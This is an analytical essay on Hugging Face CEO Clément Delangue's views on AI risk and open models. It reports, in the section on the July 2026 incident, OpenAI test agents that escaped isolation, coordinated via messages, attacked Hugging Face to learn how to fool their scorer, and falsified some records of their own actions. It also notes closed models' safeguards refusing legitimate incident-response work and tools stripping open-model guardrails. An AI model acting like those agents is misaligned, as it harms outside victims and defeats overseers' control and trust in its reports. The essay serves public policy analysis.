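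Some versions of the marketing charge can't be disproved, because nothing a lab does could count against them if both warnings and embarrassing security failures are marketing. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a Bluesky user told the journalist Casey Newton that this was "basically a marketing pitch for their models", according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, called such arguments "invitations to stop thinking about AI".

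Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence than anyone's assurances. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He said no incident had prompted the delay. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

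Sceptics can fairly call that a small benefit for a great deal of publicity. But the forecast measures the effect on the arrival of dangerous AI, whereas Anthropic's sincerity should be judged by what the delay cost the company, which could be a lot even if the benefit to everyone else is tiny. The pause on new releases probably matters more commercially, since a model that isn't on sale earns nothing from the public. Both decisions suggest that Anthropic takes its own warnings seriously.

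Delangue can accept nearly all of this, because he concedes that some of the people doing the marketing believe what they say. Sincere belief can still benefit a firm by helping it recruit people who share the belief and by giving executives an honourable reason for decisions that also protect revenue. The evidence on sincerity mainly counts against those who allege a conscious plot. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of extinction from AI, replied to that charge in 2023 that "Conscious fakery has an off switch," so he would have been more hopeful of persuading Altman if Altman were faking.

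### Checking the warnings themselves

Outsiders can test some claims of danger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and measures whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the Glasswing announcement, became the first to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range.

By December, OpenAI's models had gone much further. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models took over a hardened network without human help in every run they completed. The testers had not planted a way in, and the models carried out original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded.

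The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. The result therefore doesn't measure how likely a company is to be hacked by someone using the ordinary public version. It does show that the ability is real, and the institute said it supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models' cyber capabilities. Delangue predicted in May that Mythos would cause no catastrophe, and a laboratory test can't disprove that. But a government tester with nothing to sell found much the same ability that the labs describe, so marketing is a poor explanation for the labs' claims about it.

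No comparable test exists for extinction. Amodei has put his p(doom) between 10 and 25 per cent, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said in September that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10 per cent. As Wright objected, nobody has a formula for calculating such numbers, and that applies equally to Delangue's figure of nearly zero. The labs have some credibility on what comes next because they successfully predicted what models can do to a computer network, but the step from breaking into a company to ending humanity involves many assumptions that a cyber range can't test.

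Some people share Delangue's distrust of the labs but accept more of the labs' warnings than he does. In *P(doom)*, Ronacher (2026) largely agreed with Amodei's observations and concerns, though he did not expect extinction. He objected that Amodei's plan to slow development would leave a few American companies deciding who could use the technology. The programmer antirez believes AI may soon be very dangerous and expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier lab. Their position is easier to defend than the charge of doom marketing because it doesn't require the warnings to be false or the people who issue them to be cynical.

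## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the claim that open models are safer

In July 2026, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the computers of Delangue's company, Hugging Face. The attack was the hardest test of his claim that open models are safer. He argues that it shows why defenders need open models. People who fear losing control of AI reply that the attack is what they have been warning about.

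### The attack and the investigation

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. On 8 July it started tens of thousands of them in test environments that should have isolated them from one another. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public, and others on an internal research model. Neither model had the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

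*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs much of what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

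OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and stealing the answers seems to have mattered less. The evidence for these motives is the reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked. The agents had also falsified some records of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators checked, though only on a small scale.

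*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, and that they spent roughly two and a half of those days inside its systems. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose they were. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

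When Delangue tells the story, he most often talks about the clean-up. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help them read a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that they first tried commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards two weeks earlier to get the government's restrictions lifted, so the government's concern about hacking may have made Fable less useful to Hugging Face.

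The staff ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on their own computers. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, without sending any stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face's monitoring, which also used AI, had already detected the break-in, so GLM 5.2 helped the company understand the attack but not detect it. Hugging Face also wrote in its disclosure, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

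### What Delangue made of it

On 20 July, a day before OpenAI came forward, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quoted Delangue's first interpretation of the attack. "Attackers are already using agents, and they obviously don't respect any guardrails," he said, so defenders needed the same capabilities. He thought his team had caught the attack before "the initiating humans" got involved, but there were none. He had described a contest between criminals and defenders, but the attack came from a test that OpenAI, a respected company, had lost track of.

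Delangue then asked OpenAI to commit $100 million in computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences, which would also have helped Hugging Face itself. He discussed the request in a CNN interview on 31 July, which Novak (2026) covered in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*. He said the two companies were having "good conversations", and added that "this cyberattack is a crime". He said Hugging Face didn't want to sue and, as a start-up of about 200 people, lacked the legal resources anyway.

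By September, Delangue had turned the episode into a general argument. He addressed the United Nations Security Council by video on 23 September, at a meeting where Altman and Amodei also spoke. "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," he said (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*). He meant the gap between attackers and defenders, but also the gaps between a handful of companies and everyone else, and between a handful of countries and everyone else. He asked for global monitoring standards and a duty to disclose incidents, including the full record of what the agents did.

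Those gaps need different remedies. Giving every defender a strong open model narrows the gap between a hospital and a large technology company, but it gives attackers the same model. Whether defenders benefit more than attackers depends on who can use it better. Others shared Delangue's worry about concentration. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, leading AI developers told the same meeting that AI might concentrate power in too few hands, as well as escape human control and help people make biological weapons.

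At a WIRED event in Miami on 5 November, Delangue put his p(doom) close to zero and said that many other things could destroy the world. Jornal 24 Horas' *O risco da IA para a humanidade é ‘próximo de zero’* (2026) also reported his call to make sure autonomous cyberattacks are illegal, so that somebody has to answer for them. In July he had said the attack was already a crime. His later wording is more careful and probably more accurate, because computer crime laws are mostly written for people who break in on purpose, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to do that. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

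Someone can consistently expect autonomous cyberattacks and dismiss extinction. But an episode in which hundreds of agents escaped a test and attacked an outside company should raise anyone's estimate of extinction risk at least slightly. Delangue's estimate can stay near zero only if it was very low to begin with, or if he thinks the later steps towards catastrophe are extremely unlikely.

### How much of the safety case the attack supports

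Across his testimony and speeches, Delangue argues that open models are safer because outsiders can inspect them and defenders can use them without asking permission. He also argues that wide use helps people find and repair flaws sooner, and that competition prevents any one company from holding a dangerous lead.

The attack shows that outsiders need to inspect the labs, but it is weaker evidence that they need the weights. The failure was in how OpenAI ran its test. Someone with a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol could have studied how it behaves when a task is impossible, but would not have known that 1,200 agents were exchanging messages inside OpenAI's systems. Wijk and colleagues learned that from more than a thousand transcripts, without OpenAI having to publish a model.

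OpenAI did have to give the investigators access, however. It agreed to an investigation covering only a narrow range of dates, which excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. It could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators wrote that they had noted every cut that was important to their conclusions. Delangue's proposal for compulsory disclosure would fix this problem directly, and a closed lab could comply with it while remaining closed.

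His argument about defenders' access is the strongest. Hugging Face had an urgent and legitimate need, and the closed models did not meet it. A closed lab could approve security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them, which would have solved much of the problem. But a small organisation may not think of applying until it is under attack, and it would still have to send sensitive data to another company. Running an open model on the organisation's own machines avoids both problems.

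The same facts undermine Delangue's claim that defenders need capabilities equal to the attackers'. Business Insider, which Forlini cites, put GLM 5.2 on a par with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents that GLM 5.2 helped investigate ran on a newer OpenAI model and an unreleased one. Hugging Face needed a good model that would follow its instructions, but didn't need the best in the world. A government could therefore restrict the weights of only the most capable models, and defenders would still have the model Hugging Face used in July.

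The evidence on repair is mixed. Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, and Delangue told the Security Council that the company's AI systems were now fixing weaknesses before attackers found them. But closed models are also used for this work. In October the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Project Glasswing had already used a closed model in the same way.

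The PHP case also shows the weakness of any defence that relies on patching. Word of the flaws leaked early, and each website then had to install the fix before somebody attacked it. Häggström (2026), in *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster*, thought those days were probably the worst that computer security had ever seen. He had earlier compared OpenAI's plan to "help people patch bugs" to a drug company that releases a virus and offers the medicine for it. SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation. Patching may have worked this time, but it would be badly strained by a model, open or closed, that found flaws faster than website owners could install fixes.

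Competition produced the model that Hugging Face used, which gives Delangue's argument some support, but the model was Chinese, and he had spent two years warning about dependence on Chinese models. David Sacks drew a different lesson, writing that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". If every developer followed that advice, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest. Competition can therefore weaken developers' precautions, even if it also limits their power as Delangue expects.

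### The objections the attack does not settle

Hugging Face could use GLM 5.2 on attack data for much the same reason that a criminal could. Delangue conceded in 2023 that open systems can attract malicious actors, and he now replies that defenders need the same freedom. But developers can't rely on the guardrails they build into open models. According to Forkast, an investigation involving the Financial Times showed in May 2026 that a free tool could strip the protections from major open models within minutes.

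Researchers have looked for safeguards that survive this. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from an open model's training data. The model resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it the missing information. It could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt. The method suits knowledge that few people need, but would be harder to apply to hacking, which relies on the same skills as ordinary programming.

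A developer can also measure how dangerous a model could be made before releasing its weights. In 2025, before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al.) reported that this copy was still less capable in those areas than o3, a closed model OpenAI was already selling. That was a reasonable argument for releasing gpt-oss. The same test might give a very different result for a model able to take over a hardened network, as OpenAI's model did in the UK AI Security Institute's December tests. If a developer misjudged such a model and released its weights, it could not recall them.

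Delangue's claim that open models are safer is hardest to defend in biology. A software company can write a fix in days and send it to every user, but even the COVID-19 vaccines, which scientists developed unusually fast, took most of a year to reach the public. If a model helped someone make a dangerous virus, giving the same model to every hospital would not remove that delay. The attack on Hugging Face provides little evidence about this risk, and Delangue's examples of successful defence also come from software.

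The remaining objection is that the attack itself fits what people who warn about loss of control have long predicted, which is that capable systems would pursue a goal by means their operators had not allowed. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot". Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) included it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a review of the year's evidence for their view that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

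Delangue told the Security Council that human-like descriptions of AI and images from science fiction stoke public fear, which leads to poor decisions. He has a point about the language. The agents were trying to get a passing score on a test, but they gave themselves names and wrote messages about their "collective", so it is easy to read their behavior as a rebellion.

But the warning holds even if the agents are nothing like people and wish nobody harm. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Yet more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at that stage quickly joined in. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face, and OpenAI was at fault for not having it. But it would not have changed what the agents were trying to do, and containment becomes harder as models get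 better at breaking into computer systems.

Security specialists disagree about how alarming this is. The experts interviewed in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) think that established security controls can largely handle hacking by agents. SecurityWeek's *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported that researchers increasingly find it plausible that AI could break away and follow its own agenda. Both could be right, since effective controls only help where someone has installed them. Hugging Face, a company of about 200 people, did notice this attack and stop it.

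If thousands of organisations ran agents like these on open models, nearly all of them would have less money and expertise than OpenAI, which missed the attack for a week. OpenAI could correct its own systems afterwards, but the developer of an open model could only publish a better version and could not make anyone switch to it. Delangue can answer that the potential victims would have strong models too. That may be enough for attacks on computer networks, though one successful defence is weak evidence.

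### The sale to Nvidia

In early September, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem" and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to build on it (Yildirim, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'*). In November, Jornal 24 Horas described Hugging Face as owned by Nvidia, but neither company appears to have announced that the sale has closed.

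The sale will make Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, the owner of the main place where people find open models. This is awkward for Delangue, who calls concentration the biggest risk. About eight months earlier, Hugging Face had refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia because it did not want a single dominant investor, it told the Financial Times. As recently as July, Delangue had argued in *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* that the industry needed competition, not consolidation.

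Nvidia will not own the models, and people who have downloaded one can keep it. But the platform's owner will decide which models visitors see first, which chips the software supports best and what business customers pay. In his 2025 interview, Delangue said to look at a company's incentives instead of trusting its intentions. By that rule, Nvidia should want open models to spread, because most people who run them need chips. As Yildirim points out, OpenAI and Google are designing their own chips, so Nvidia has a growing reason to seek other customers. It has much less reason to help those customers run their models on a rival's hardware, so its promise is most likely to come under pressure there.

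The sale also gives Delangue a larger stake in the argument. As a co-founder he presumably stands to profit from it, and Nvidia would lose business if governments restricted open models or slowed AI down. Huang shares his view of the danger. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang told CBS the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, a few weeks after saying that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Delangue held most of his views long before Nvidia made its offer, so the money can't explain them. But he can no longer present Hugging Face as a small, neutral company facing a few giants now that it has agreed to join Nvidia.
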